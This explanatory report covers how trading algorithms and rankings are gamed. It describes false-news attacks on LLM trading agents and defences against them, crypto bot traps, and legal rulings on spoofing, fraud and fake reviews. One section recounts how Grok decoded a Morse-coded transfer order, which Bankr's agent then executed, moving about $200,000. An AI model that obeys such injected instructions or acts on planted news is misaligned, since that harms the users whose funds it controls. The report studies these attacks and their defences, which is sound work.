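Zhang and Stadie asked four models whether individual passages were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones. In a feed of 1,000 articles with one fake, a filter with those rates would probably remove the fake, along with about 460 genuine articles. When the models were told that exactly one of five passages was false, they picked the right one 94% of the time, but a real system would not have that information.

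Even this strict filter removed only 35% of the fake articles when the researchers changed one fact in a genuine article instead of inventing a whole event. The altered articles reversed 32% of opposing forecasts, with or without the filter.

Another defence splits the news archive into eight parts, makes a separate forecast from each and reports the median, so one false article can affect only one forecast. Splitting the archive reduced reversals from 82% to 14%, but four differently written versions of the same story raised the figure to 38%. Combining the filter with the split archive stopped the four versions, but was less effective against 16 altered copies of a genuine article. The combination also changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack, compared with 9% for running the system again. A system that searches the open web can't split its archive this way.

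### Checking the source and limiting the trade

Restricting a trading system to news from approved sources would not have blocked the Associated Press tweet, which came from the agency's real account. The litecoin story came from a commercial press-release service, and the Avon offer came from the SEC's database. An approved list might have blocked Craig's tweets, because his accounts only resembled the real ones. Zhang and Stadie did not test such a list, but they point out that one that included paid press-release services would still let their attacker through.

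Wang and Saxena suggest acting only on claims that the company itself formally made, for example in an EDGAR filing. That rule would have rejected the Avon offer, because it came from a supposed buyer. It would also reject a genuine offer from an outside buyer until the company responded.

Waiting for a second report helps only if the second outlet has checked the facts itself. When CNBC repeated the tariff claim, a program that only counted sources would have counted two. A useful rule would have to trace each report to its origin and treat copies as one source. Waiting also delays the trade, although the slower price moves that Lopez-Lira and Tang found suggest that some profit may remain after the first reaction.

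A limit on trade size could reduce losses from false news even when the system cannot tell that the news is false. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each piece of false good news led the agent to buy about $16,000 of stock, or 80% of what it could spend. If the price then fell 5%, the agent would lose $800, compared with $50 if the system allowed only $1,000 on an unconfirmed report. The same limit would also reduce the profit from true news. Neither the limit nor the rule about company filings has been tested.

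Wang and Saxena tested trading systems that divided the work among several language models. In one, three models analysed the same information from different angles, a fourth combined their analyses and a fifth made the trade. This reduced the success rate of false news from 75% to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, the success rate stayed at 74%, because the discussion produced an apparent agreement around the false story. A simpler chain, in which a risk reviewer assessed a news analyst's report before a trader acted on it, cut the rate to 28%.

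### How far do these experiments apply to real markets?

All the trading experiments used past prices, which could not react to the simulated trades. In a real market, a trader who knows that a story is false can buy from the programs that are selling, which limits the fall and earns a profit when the price recovers. Such buying may explain why the Associated Press tweet had such a brief effect. But other traders can make a fall worse by copying the sellers or withdrawing their orders, as some did in the crash of May 2010.

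Wang and Saxena worry that thousands of agents might read the same false post and trade in the same direction at once. If 1,000 agents each bought $16,000 of stock, they would buy $16 million in total. That might matter for a small company with few waiting orders, but hardly for Apple. The researchers did not simulate this scenario, and they don't know how many agents it would take to cause a crash.

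The agents were also probably simpler than a professional system. Wang and Saxena argue that a small, cheap model is realistic for private investors, because slower models may miss the chance to trade on fresh news. When they tried GPT-5, a more capable model, five of their strongest attacks still changed its decision 45% of the time. GPT-5 was more cautious in some situations, refusing to act on the false report of an arrest for the two stocks it had not planned to buy.

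Little public evidence exists about how firms use language models to trade. Rizvani and colleagues surveyed 27 people in the financial industry, mostly at asset managers and hedge funds. About 70% said that using AI for news analysis or news-driven trading was at least somewhat common, and nine said they used or planned to use it to score news. The researchers chose whom to invite, and only a third replied. The answers don't show how many systems can place an order without human approval.

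Private investors can now use such systems too. In 2026 the US broker Robinhood began a trial that lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts, according to Wang and Saxena, and two other brokers followed. Brokers' records could show how many of these agents trade on the same story within seconds after it appears. Evidence of this kind is missing from the Associated Press case.

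## How are automated cryptocurrency traders lured into losses?

On Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network, anyone can read other people's purchases before they go through. Some traders run bots that profit from this advance notice, and others trap these bots by planting purchases, or whole markets, for them to find. Two such traps took about $25 million in April 2023 and about $7.5 million in June 2026. In a different scheme in May 2026, someone obtained about $200,000 in tokens from an AI trading agent by getting another AI system to write the order.

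### How sandwich trading works

Ethereum records transactions in batches called blocks and adds a new block about every 12 seconds. A transaction normally waits in the mempool, a queue that anyone can read, until it is added to a block.

Many people on Ethereum trade with a pool, a program that holds two currencies and sets the price from the amounts it has left. A common type keeps the product of the two amounts constant:

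ETH in the pool × tokens in the pool = k

Suppose a pool holds 100 ETH (ether, Ethereum's own currency) and 100,000 tokens, so their product, k, is 10,000,000. Ignoring fees, someone who pays in 10 ETH should receive 100,000 − 10,000,000 / 110, or about 9,091 tokens.

Sandwich trading means buying just before another person's pending purchase and selling just after it, to profit from the price rise the purchase causes. A bot that finds the 10 ETH purchase in the queue could sandwich it as follows.

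| Step | ETH in the pool afterwards | Tokens in the pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100,000 |
| Bot pays 10 ETH for 9,091 tokens | 110 | 90,909 |
| Buyer pays 10 ETH for 7,576 tokens | 120 | 83,333 |
| Bot sells 9,091 tokens for 11.80 ETH | 108.20 | 92,424 |

The bot makes 1.80 ETH and the buyer receives 17% fewer tokens. She can protect herself with a slippage limit, the smallest number of tokens she will accept. With a limit of 9,000, her purchase would fail if the bot bought first, and the bot could not profit from the price rise her purchase would have caused.

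Sandwich trading depends on seeing a purchase before it goes through. Operators of layer-2 networks, which process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum, commonly keep the queue of pending transactions private. *How to Serve Your Sandwich?* (2026) searched for sandwich trading on these networks and found no evidence of sustained or economically meaningful activity.

### Who decides the order of the trades

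A sandwich works only if the three trades happen in the right order. The network randomly selects a validator, a user who has deposited 32 ETH, to propose each block. According to the indictment, as summarised in *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motions to Dismiss* (2024), 90% of validators use MEV-Boost, a program that lets them sell the right to arrange the block. MEV stands for maximal extractable value, the most that anyone can earn by adding, leaving out or reordering a block's transactions.

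The bot sends its two trades, with the victim's purchase between them, to a specialist called a builder. The builder combines many such bundles into a block and passes it to an intermediary called a relay. The relay shows the validator only the header, a short summary of the block. After the validator signs the header, which commits it to the block, the relay releases the contents. This order protects the bots, because a validator that saw their trades before committing could rearrange them.

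### The trap of April 2023

Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found a way to see the trades first. Prosecutors charged them with fraud and money laundering, and a judge acquitted them of all charges in November 2026.

The brothers set up 16 validators at a cost of 529.5 ETH, or about $880,000, according to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site. Most of this was deposits, which remain the validator's property unless the network imposes a penalty. According to CoinDesk's *Brothers Accused of $25M Ethereum Exploit as U.S. Reveals Fraud Charges* (2024), the indictment alleges that they targeted three traders and used earlier bait transactions to learn how the traders' bots behaved.

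Late on 2 April, Universal Time, one of their validators was due to propose a block. The following sequence combines the court order, as described in UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case* (2026), with a technical report by MEV-Boost's developer, Flashbots' *Post mortem*:

1. The brothers put eight purchases of tokens into the public queue, with no slippage limits.
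2. Several bots built sandwiches around these purchases. A builder put the sandwiches in a block, and a relay called Ultra Sound offered it to the brothers' validator.
3. The validator signed a header in which two essential fields were set to zero, which made the block invalid.
4. The relay tried to publish the block, and the network rejected it. The relay released the contents to the brothers anyway.
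5. The brothers used the contents to build a second block. They kept the bots' purchases but replaced their own eight purchases with sales of the same tokens.
6. The network accepted the second block. The bots' purchases drove up the prices, and the brothers sold to the pools at the top.

BTC-ECHO, a German news site, reported that the bots were left with almost worthless tokens. The US Department of Justice's *Two Brothers Arrested for Attacking Ethereum Blockchain and Stealing $25M in Cryptocurrency* put the brothers' takings at about $25 million in about 12 seconds. Flashbots had estimated about $20 million soon after the event. The network fined the validator about 1 ETH, then worth around $1,800, for signing two blocks in the same turn.

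### Why the bots put so much money at risk

Because the baits had no slippage limits, bots could profit by spending far more than the baits were worth. Suppose the 10 ETH purchase in the earlier example is a bait with no slippage limit. A bot that first spends 900 ETH receives 90,000 tokens, which it can sell for 909.90 ETH after the bait goes through. Its profit is 9.90 ETH, almost the full value of the bait, compared with 1.80 ETH when it spent only 10 ETH.

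Builders promise that a bundle goes through either in full or not at all, so spending 900 ETH to earn 9.90 looks safe. But after the bot's purchase, the pool holds 1,000 ETH and only 10,000 tokens, and a token costs 100 times its starting price. Suppose the person who set the bait replaces it with a sale of 40,000 tokens, which were worth 40 ETH at the start. That sale brings in 800 ETH, and the bot's 90,000 tokens would then sell for only about 129 ETH.

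### The bait and the software flaw

The brothers would have lost money without the flaw in the relay, because the bots would have completed their sandwiches and kept most of what the baits paid in. The flaw alone would still have let the brothers look inside a block and rearrange it, but they would have been limited to whatever sandwiches it happened to contain. The baits let them choose the tokens and make the bots' stakes much larger.

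Baiting the bots was gaming, because anyone may place a purchase in the queue and the bots reacted as their owners had programmed them to. Seeing the block early is closer to an intrusion, because the relay released information it should have withheld. However, the relay did so because it failed to check a bad header that the brothers sent through the normal channel, not because they broke into it.

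Relays began installing a patch less than 12 hours later. They now withhold a block's contents unless they have published the block. While investigating, the developers found that a validator could also get the contents by asking for them too late in its turn, so they set a cut-off of two seconds. Some honest validators then missed their turns, so the relays extended the cut-off to three seconds.

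Miller writes in *Disclosure*, a post on the Flashbots forum, that whoever was behind the trap privately reported another weakness in the system on 21 April, one that nobody had used. Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, identifies the Peraire-Bueno brothers as the people behind the trap.

None of these repairs changed how the bots chose their trades. The brothers' lawyers cited a 2021 CoinDesk article about a trader who had made $250,000 by "poisoning" front-runners, who trade ahead of other people's pending orders. MEV-Boost came into use only in September 2022, so that trader cannot have exploited the same flaw.

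### The trap for JaredFromSubway

The trap of June 2026 targeted a bot known as JaredFromSubway and did not need a faulty relay or a validator. Torpey (2026) reports in *Infamous Front-Running Crypto Bot 'Jaredfromsubway' Gets Tricked and Drained for $7.5M* that one analysis linked the bot to roughly 70% of sandwich attacks on Ethereum between November 2024 and October 2025. The bot and an earlier version had made 6.4 million transactions.

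The attacker exploited approvals, a routine feature of Ethereum. Before a program can trade someone's tokens, the owner must permit it to spend them, usually up to a set amount. The permission lasts until the program uses it up or the owner revokes it.

The attacker created 66 fake tokens over several weeks, according to Torpey's summary of an account by the security company Blockaid. Some imitated the well-known currencies WETH, a tradable form of ether, and USDC and USDT, which are each meant to be worth a dollar. The attacker also set up sham pools in which the fakes appeared to trade at profitable prices.

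To use these pools, the bot had to give the attacker's programs permission to spend its real WETH, USDC and USDT. At first, each trade used up its permission immediately, so granting it did no harm. The attacker then introduced trades that left part of the permission unused. The bot did not revoke the rest, and it kept accepting new trades because they were profitable.

Protos' *MEV bot JaredFromSubway.eth loses $7.5M to approvals honeypot* cites an analysis by software developer Banteg, which found that the bot received small profits in real currency over 97 blocks. If the blocks were consecutive, this part of the scheme lasted about 20 minutes. The attacker then used the accumulated permissions to withdraw about $2.6 million in WETH, $2.9 million in USDC and $2 million in USDT.

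The bot's operator sent the attacker a message on the blockchain that began "Well played". It asked for about half of the money back within 48 hours and threatened legal action otherwise. The attacker has since moved some of the funds through Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. (Many early reports put the loss at $15 million, twice the actual amount.)

### Why the bot kept accepting the trades

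The operator has not published the bot's software, but the bot's behaviour fits a simple test that calculates what the bot would hold after a trade and accepts the trade if that is more than it holds now. All the bait trades would have passed because their small profits were real. Such a test would ignore an unused permission, because it does not change what the bot holds.

Suppose a trade earns a bot 0.01 WETH but leaves a stranger with permission to spend 500 of the bot's WETH. The test records a gain of 0.01 WETH, but the trade loses money on average if there is more than a 1 in 50,000 chance that the stranger will take the 500 WETH. A bot that revoked every leftover permission in the same transaction could have taken the small profits and kept its funds.

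Torpey writes that the attacker appears to have targeted the bot's operating logic rather than a bug in its code. The distinction is slight, because a missing instruction to revoke permissions is also a programming fault. The designers of Timber Hill's program in Oslo also left a gap that didn't matter until someone looked for it.

The repeated small profits may also have reassured the bot's operator, who would have seen its accounts grow if they had checked during those 97 blocks.

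### How Grok's reply moved Bankr's tokens

Bankr is a trading agent that takes orders in plain language, including orders posted on X. It automatically creates a cryptocurrency wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. One of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's AI assistant, which answers questions from the public on X. Grok therefore had a wallet, although no person was using it to trade.

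In May 2026 someone posted a message in Morse code, and Grok decoded it in a public reply. The decoded text was an order to Bankr to transfer tokens. Bankr treated the reply as an instruction from the owner of Grok's wallet and sent 3 billion DRB tokens, worth about $200,000, to a wallet the attacker had chosen. The Insider, a Russian-language news site, gives this account, based on a CryptoSlate report and statements by Bankr's developer. The attacker had noticed beforehand that Grok's wallet held a membership token that allowed larger transfers.

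Bankr's developer said 80% of the value had been returned. He planned to discuss the rest with DRB's holders, who might let the attacker keep it as an informal reward for finding the weakness.

An earlier version of Bankr ignored Grok's replies to prevent prompt injection, but the developers did not carry this rule over to the latest version. The rule would have stopped the attack regardless of how well either language model understood the message. After the theft, the developers restored the ban on commands from Grok's account and advised owners of similar wallets to turn off orders by public reply.

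### The theft from 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 May 2026, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 of its users' wallets. It suspended all transactions and promised to repay the losses. Some users reported losing as much as $150,000 from a single wallet, according to Bitcoinist (2026), but nobody has confirmed the total.

Yu Xian, the founder of the security firm SlowMist, thought the attacker had again exploited the connection between Grok and Bankr, partly through prompt injection. He found three wallets linked to the attacker that held $440,000. One victim, the technology entrepreneur Austen Allred, saw no sign that anyone else had logged in to his Bankr account. He suspected the attacker had obtained the private keys, the secret codes that control a wallet. Bankr warned users to check their devices for malware.

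If the attacker stole the keys, this was ordinary theft, not gaming. Bankr's logs could show which happened, because a manipulated agent would have received an order before each transfer, while someone with the keys could have moved the money without using the agent.

### Fixed rules and language models

The defence motion describes the bots' trades in the 2023 case as "pre-programmed". The lawyers had a reason to stress this, because they argued that the brothers had not changed the bots' decisions with any false statement. A pre-programmed bot might also contain a learned part, such as a model that estimates how much to pay a builder. But a sandwich requires little prediction, because the pool's formula gives the exact profit once a bot has found a pending purchase. These bots and JaredFromSubway therefore most likely used fixed rules to choose their trades.

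Both traps are therefore weak evidence about learned systems. The bots' calculations were probably correct, but they left out the chance that someone would break up a bundle or use a leftover permission. A model trained on past trades could have left out the same risks if no earlier bundle had been broken up and no leftover permission had led to a theft.

Bankr's case involved language models, but it is not clear that either misread anything. Grok seems to have decoded the message accurately. A person with $200,000 in a linked wallet would probably have hesitated before posting a payment order, so Grok may not have adequately accounted for the consequences of its reply. Bankr then carried out a clearly worded order from the account that controlled the wallet. The published accounts do not reveal whether Bankr's language model classified the order as genuine or whether ordinary code had already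 approved everything from that account. If the code had, the failure was in access control, and even a perfect language model would not have prevented it.

Anyone can trace transfers in Ethereum's public records, so the losses in the first two cases are easier to verify than most gains from spoofing. The records don't include the bots' software, which runs elsewhere. Bait that no bot took looks the same in the records as a careless purchase by an ordinary trader, so researchers can't easily calculate how often the traps fail.

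## When is outwitting an algorithm illegal?

Judges have reached opposite results in cases that look alike. Michael Coscia went to prison for misleading trading algorithms in a scheme that made $1.4 million. The Peraire-Bueno brothers took about $25 million from trading bots, and the judge who acquitted them found that they had committed no fraud. The rulings depended on whether the defendant had sent a false statement or signal, who received it, whether it changed what the recipient did, and what the market's rules were. None of the four rulings below depended on whether the software used machine learning or fixed rules.

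| Defendants | Main charges | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larsen and Veiby | Market manipulation | Acquitted, 2012 | Their trades fitted the wording of the ban but did not deserve punishment |
| Coscia | Spoofing, commodities fraud | Conviction upheld, 2017 | He meant to cancel his large orders when he placed them |
| Avraham Eisenberg | Commodities fraud, manipulation, wire fraud | Convictions overturned, 2025 | He made no false statement to the platform, and two charges were in the wrong court |
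| The Peraire-Bueno brothers | Wire fraud, money laundering | Acquitted, 2026 | They made no false statement that mattered |

### Can a real trade be a false signal?

Norwegian law bans trades and orders that give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, or that secure an artificial price. The Oslo District Court convicted Larsen and Veiby on both grounds in 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 90 and 120 days and ordered them to give up 105,000 and 165,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later. It held, among other things, that the ban on securing an artificial price applied only if the price lasted for some time.

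The Supreme Court of Norway rejected that reading. It cited a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice that a price need not last any particular time to be artificial. In that case, a trader pushed a share's price down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at €80.15, so the trader could make almost 10%.

The Norwegian judges agreed that Larsen and Veiby's small purchases fitted the wording of both bans. Unlike the many traders who buy shares to profit from a price swing, the two bought them to create one. The purchases were misleading even though they were real and sometimes lost money. Other investors could see that the orders came through one broker, but not that one person had placed them all, and might have mistaken the activity for genuine interest in the shares.

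The majority acquitted the men anyway, because Norwegian courts can excuse conduct that a law's wording covers but its makers did not mean to punish. Justice Webster, who wrote the main opinion, gave examples of ordinary trading that creates a false impression but is not a crime. An investor who wants a large number of shares may place only small orders to hide her interest. A famous investor may buy a share because he expects others to copy him, then sell once they have pushed up the price.

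Webster held it against the men that they clearly intended to move the price and had no worthy purpose. In their favour, she noted that they had traded openly and given no false information. Experts and other market participants considered the method generally acceptable. The men were small traders, and they usually bought less than the program offered at its best price, so other traders had little reason to think the share was too cheap. They had also prompted Timber Hill to fix its program. Webster wrote that she had reached her conclusion with some doubt.

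The two dissenting judges would have convicted. Justice Tønder thought only a legitimate purpose could excuse the trades, and that the men's sole purpose was to profit from prices they had distorted. They could have reported the weakness to the financial regulator and asked whether they could keep using it.

### What makes an order a spoof?

In 2010 the US Congress banned spoofing, which the law defines as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before ..." A spoofing order may look like any other, and anyone can accept it while it lasts. It is illegal because the trader already plans to cancel it when placing it.

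Coscia relied on this resemblance in his appeal, arguing that his orders were real because other traders could accept them, and often did. According to the Seventh Circuit's *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), this argument confused "illusory orders with an illusion of market movement". The orders existed but gave a false impression of demand.

Cancelling orders proves little by itself. Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Some lawful orders even include a condition for cancelling them, such as a fill-or-kill order, which the exchange cancels unless it can complete the whole trade at once. But a trader who places a fill-or-kill order wants the trade to happen. Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia never wanted his large orders to trade, and they used his software and his trading records to do so:

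- His programs automatically cancelled any large order that was at risk of trading.
- On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones.
- Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second. For other high-frequency traders, the figure was 65%.
- His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade. For other traders, the ratio ranged from 0.91 to 2.64.

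A simple example shows how decoys produce such a high ratio. A trader who places three orders for 100 contracts and one for 5, and trades only the 5, has an average order of 76.25 contracts and an average trade of 5, which gives a ratio of about 15. A trader who places orders of similar sizes and cancels some of them has a ratio near 1.

The programs' designer also testified that he understood Coscia to want a "reaction from the other algorithms". No single piece of evidence was conclusive, but the appeal judges thought a jury could easily infer Coscia's intention from all of it together.

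### Was the spoofing ban too vague?

The US Constitution forbids criminal laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit, or that officials can enforce them as they please. Coscia argued that the spoofing ban failed on both counts. Congress had put "spoofing" in quotation marks as if the industry had an agreed definition, which it did not, and the CFTC had not issued a rule to explain the term.

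The appeal court answered that the law needed no outside definition because it contains its own. It also held that the need to prove intent limits whom prosecutors can charge. Even if the ban were unclear for some other trader, the court reasoned, Coscia could not benefit from that, because the ban plainly covered his own conduct.

The intent requirement may be harder to apply to a program that learns to spoof by itself, as one did in Byrd's simulation. Coscia's programmer could tell a jury what Coscia wanted. If a program like Byrd's ran on a real exchange, prosecutors might have to show that its owner knew the program was spoofing and let it continue.

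### Is it fraud to deceive a program?

Fraud is a separate offence from spoofing, and US courts have disagreed about how far it covers trading tricks. In *US v. Vorley et al*, heard in the Northern District of Illinois, two traders argued that spoofing could not be wire fraud because they had made no express false statement. Judge John Tharp replied, "That is not the law." Three former JPMorgan traders argued more narrowly that their spoof orders had not misrepresented an essential part of any bargain. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeal court covering Illinois, rejected that argument in August 2025, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Seventh Circuit Holds Spoofing Is Fraud* (2025).

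Federal judges in New York took a narrower view of fraud in two cryptocurrency cases. In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg emptied Mango Markets, a platform where people could borrow against the value of their trading positions. He used two accounts to bet against himself on the price of MNGO, the platform's token, then bought MNGO on three other exchanges to push the price up.

In a made-up version of the scheme, a trader uses one account to bet that 100 million MNGO will rise from 4 cents each, then pushes the price to 54 cents. That account now shows a profit of $50 million, and the platform lends him other currencies against that profit. When he stops buying MNGO, the price falls and the profit disappears, but he keeps what he borrowed. Eisenberg also sold MNGO to drive the price down and borrowed against the account that had bet on a fall, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges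 Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). He took more than $100 million in all, nearly everything on the platform. Four days later he publicly called the scheme a "highly profitable trading strategy".

Mango ran on smart contracts, programs that carry out fixed instructions on a blockchain, so it involved no machine learning. The software correctly calculated the value of Eisenberg's positions from prices he had distorted.

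A jury convicted Eisenberg on all three charges, in what the Justice Department called its first case of open-market manipulation of cryptocurrency. In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian overturned the verdict. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025) reports that he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud because the evidence did not show that Eisenberg had made false representations to Mango. The judge set aside the other two convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, so that part of the ruling does not establish that manipulating the price of MNGO was legal.

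Prosecutors have appealed the Eisenberg ruling, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*, an account of an early 2026 hearing in the Peraire-Bueno case. By the time of that hearing, the brothers' lawyers were using the ruling as a model for their own defence.

### What did the brothers misrepresent, and to whom?

Prosecutors argued that the Peraire-Bueno brothers had deceived the bots with bait purchases and had deceived the relay, the intermediary that held the block's contents, with an invalid signature from their validator. Prosecutors also claimed that the brothers had falsely presented themselves as an honest validator. According to Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules*, the defence called this nonsensical because a validator is only code and everyone could read it.

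The first trial ended without a verdict in November 2025. One juror told prosecutors that "finding the appropriate standard was a struggle for us", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *MIT-Educated Brothers Walk Free as Judge Declares $25 Million Ethereum Heist Mistrial*. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke decided that the evidence could not support a conviction.

Clarke held that the brothers had promised nothing by placing the baits. Putting a purchase in Ethereum's public queue does not commit anyone to including it in a block. BTC-Echo's *Ethereum* also quotes her remark that no trader who places a purchase there would agree to become the victim of a sandwich attack. The bots' owners assumed that the purchases would go through, but the brothers had not told them so.

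The signature was a stronger basis for the charge, since it contained two false fields. But a false statement is fraud only if it is material, meaning it could influence the person who receives it. The relay never checked the two fields, so they did not affect whether it released the block's contents. Clarke concluded that the falsehood was not material.

She separates the relay's decision from the scheme's outcome. If the signature had been correct, the relay would still have released the contents, but it would also have published a valid block, which the brothers could not have replaced. The false fields were therefore essential to the scheme, even though they did not change the relay's decision to release the contents.

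If other courts follow this approach, an operator may find it hard to claim that a lie in a data field deceived it when its software ignores that field. It would have a better case if the software read the field and acted on it. Fraud law punishes people for deceiving someone, and it is hard to say that a statement deceived anyone if the program never read it. The approach could still produce odd results, because operators with less careful software would get less protection.

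Coscia's case was easier for prosecutors because other traders did react. A witness from the trading firm Citadel said the firm had lost $480 in 400 milliseconds of trading with him, and one from Teza Technologies described a $10,000 loss in an hour. According to a summary of the ruling in the legal database Westlaw, the evidence that his deception was material included algorithms that his large orders had tricked and traders who left the market.

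### Which rules applied in the market?

Coscia traded on a regulated exchange that specifically banned his method. Clarke described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". Mango also had no terms that forbade what Eisenberg did.

Ethereum fines a validator that signs two blocks in one turn, and Clarke asked at the hearing whether that fine worked like a rule. The defence lawyer Patrick Looby said it was only a "disincentive". Prosecutor Danielle Kudla replied that terms of service were irrelevant because the brothers had set out to trick the bots at almost every step. She added that, according to its technical specifications, MEV-Boost, the software that connects validators to relays, was designed to prevent validators from changing blocks.

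The choice of market may have mattered as much as the trick. The brothers placed eight purchases that they planned to replace before the purchases could go through. Doing this on a US futures exchange would come close to the legal definition of spoofing, and prosecutors would not have needed to find a false statement. But the spoofing ban covers only exchanges and similar bodies registered with the CFTC, so it did not help prosecutors here.

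Clarke limited her ruling to the charges before her. According to Protos, she did not decide whether the brothers' conduct was moral, "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

### Fake reviews and bought followers

Laws on fake reviews can mostly be applied without deciding whether anyone deceived an algorithm. A bought review misleads the shoppers who read it, which is enough to make it illegal, whether or not it also raises the product in the search results.

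In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has specifically banned fake reviews since October 2024. A business may not write, buy or sell reviews by people who do not exist or never used the product. It also may not pay for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. Amazon sellers who refund customers in return for five-star reviews break this second ban even if the customer received the product. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per violation. In the earlier example of a $20 product, ten reviews cost the seller $80, but the penalties could in theory exceed $500,000.

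The rule also bans the sale and purchase of fake followers or views, such as those from bots, if the buyer uses them to exaggerate the buyer's own importance for a commercial purpose. It probably wouldn't cover someone who buys likes for a purely political slogan. Michael Smith's bot streams led to a conviction for wire fraud, not for breaking this rule, and he had also lied directly to companies about who his subscribers were.

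In the FTC's earlier cases, brought under a general ban on deceptive practices, defendants who settled often paid much less than the full judgment. Cure Encapsulations, which had bought Amazon reviews for a weight-loss supplement, agreed to a $12.8 million judgment in 2019. The FTC suspended it on condition that the company paid $50,000 and some overdue taxes. That year the owner of Devumi, a company that sold fake followers and views, accepted a $2.5 million judgment and had to pay $250,000 of it.

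The Bountiful Company, a maker of vitamins and supplements, paid $600,000 to settle a 2023 case that involved no fake reviews. It had asked Amazon to list new products as variations of established ones, so that the new products shared the older ones' ratings and bestseller badges. The weakness was in how Amazon grouped products, and the settlement is not evidence that a learned ranking model made a mistake.

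In December 2025 the FTC warned ten companies that they might be violating the new rule. A warning letter is an allegation and carries no penalty.

European Union law has banned businesses from posting or commissioning fake reviews since May 2022. A shop that claims its reviews come from real customers must take reasonable steps to verify this. Britain adopted a similar ban in April 2025, and its competition authority can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The authority had already investigated Google and Amazon under older law. In 2025 both companies promised to act against businesses that use fake reviews and the people who write them, and neither paid a fine.

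### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places duties on platforms rather than on the people who manipulate them. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year how their services could contribute to serious harms, for example to elections or public health. The assessment must cover the design of their recommender systems and the effect of deliberate manipulation, including fake accounts and bots. The platforms must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, and independent auditors check their work. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

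A successful attack therefore doesn't automatically mean the platform broke the law, since it may have assessed the risk properly and taken reasonable precautions but still fallen victim to a new trick. A platform that neglected those duties could be in violation even before anyone had manipulated its feed.

The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first fine under the Act. The decision concerned X's advertising archive, researchers' access to data, and its paid blue checkmarks, which could make an account look verified when nobody had properly checked who owned it. The Commission did not find that anyone had gamed X's ranking, though misleading checkmarks can help manipulators. Its proceedings over TikTok and the Romanian election deal more directly with that kind of gaming.

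### Should operators pay for predictable machines?

Webster thought that a company might reasonably choose an imperfect trading program, because automation saves money and a program that nobody could exploit might cost more to build than the company would occasionally lose. If so, those losses are a business expense. She was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program whose behaviour they could predict.

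Supporters of the Peraire-Bueno brothers made a similar case for Ethereum. The DeFi Education Fund (2025), a cryptocurrency advocacy group, asked the court to accept its brief supporting an acquittal. Coin Center, a cryptocurrency think tank, warned that a conviction would discourage people from taking part in such networks, because prosecutors would be imposing a code of conduct that the validators had never agreed to.

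Tønder objected that the algorithm's operator may not be the only one to lose money. Each time Larsen or Veiby used the method, everyone trading the share faced a false price. Swings in one of the shares affected the bank DnB NOR's own products, and the head of derivatives in its markets division contacted the Oslo exchange several times. Norwegian lawmakers had also worried about trust, since investors who fear losing money to manipulation may demand higher returns or invest elsewhere, which makes it more expensive for companies to raise capital.

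The argument for leaving the loss with the operator is strongest when the operator alone bears the loss and can repair the program. The Timber Hill case came close to this, despite complaints from DnB NOR. The argument is weaker for spoofing, because every trader can see a false order and no single firm can remove it from the order book. It is weaker still for fake reviews, because shoppers pay for bad products and honest sellers lose customers, while the shop that runs the ranking still collects its fee on each sale.

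## Why does gaming persist, and which defences reduce it?

Gaming persists mainly because faking a signal often takes less money or effort than the outcome is worth. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this trade-off mathematically. In its opening example, a school uses the number of books in a household to predict which applicants will do well. The number is a good predictor until parents learn about the rule and fill their attics with unread books.

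In the model, an operator publishes a rule *f* that accepts or rejects people. A person with true features *x* can change them to *y* at a cost *c(x, y)*, and chooses the *y* that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Acceptance is therefore worth 2 more than rejection, and a person games the rule if that costs less than 2. The operator wants to sort people by their original features, so it needs a rule that still works after everyone has reacted to it.

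Suppose a shop recommends every seller with a quality score of at least 0.70. A recommendation is worth $50 to a seller, and raising the score by 0.10 with bought reviews costs $20. Sellers can then afford to add up to 0.25, so everyone with a true score of 0.45 or more reaches 0.70. (This assumes that a seller at exactly 0.45, who breaks even, buys the reviews.) The shop could respond by raising the minimum to 0.95.

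| True score | Cost to reach 0.70 | Recommended? | Cost to reach 0.95 | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $60 | No | $110 | No |
| 0.50 | $40 | Yes | $90 | No |
| 0.70 | $0 | Yes | $50 | Yes |
| 0.90 | $0 | Yes | $10 | Yes |

The higher threshold again sorts sellers as the shop wanted, but honest sellers at 0.70 now have to spend $50 on fake reviews, which is all the recommendation is worth. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule more robust to gaming can also widen the gap between advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If a newcomer has to pay $40 for each 0.10 of false score, going from 0.70 to 0.95 costs her $100, so she drops out even though her products are as good as those of an established seller who stays.

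Raising the price of a false score does less harm to honest sellers. If each 0.10 cost $100, $50 would buy only 0.05. The shop could leave the bar at 0.70, and only sellers between 0.65 and 0.70 would cheat.

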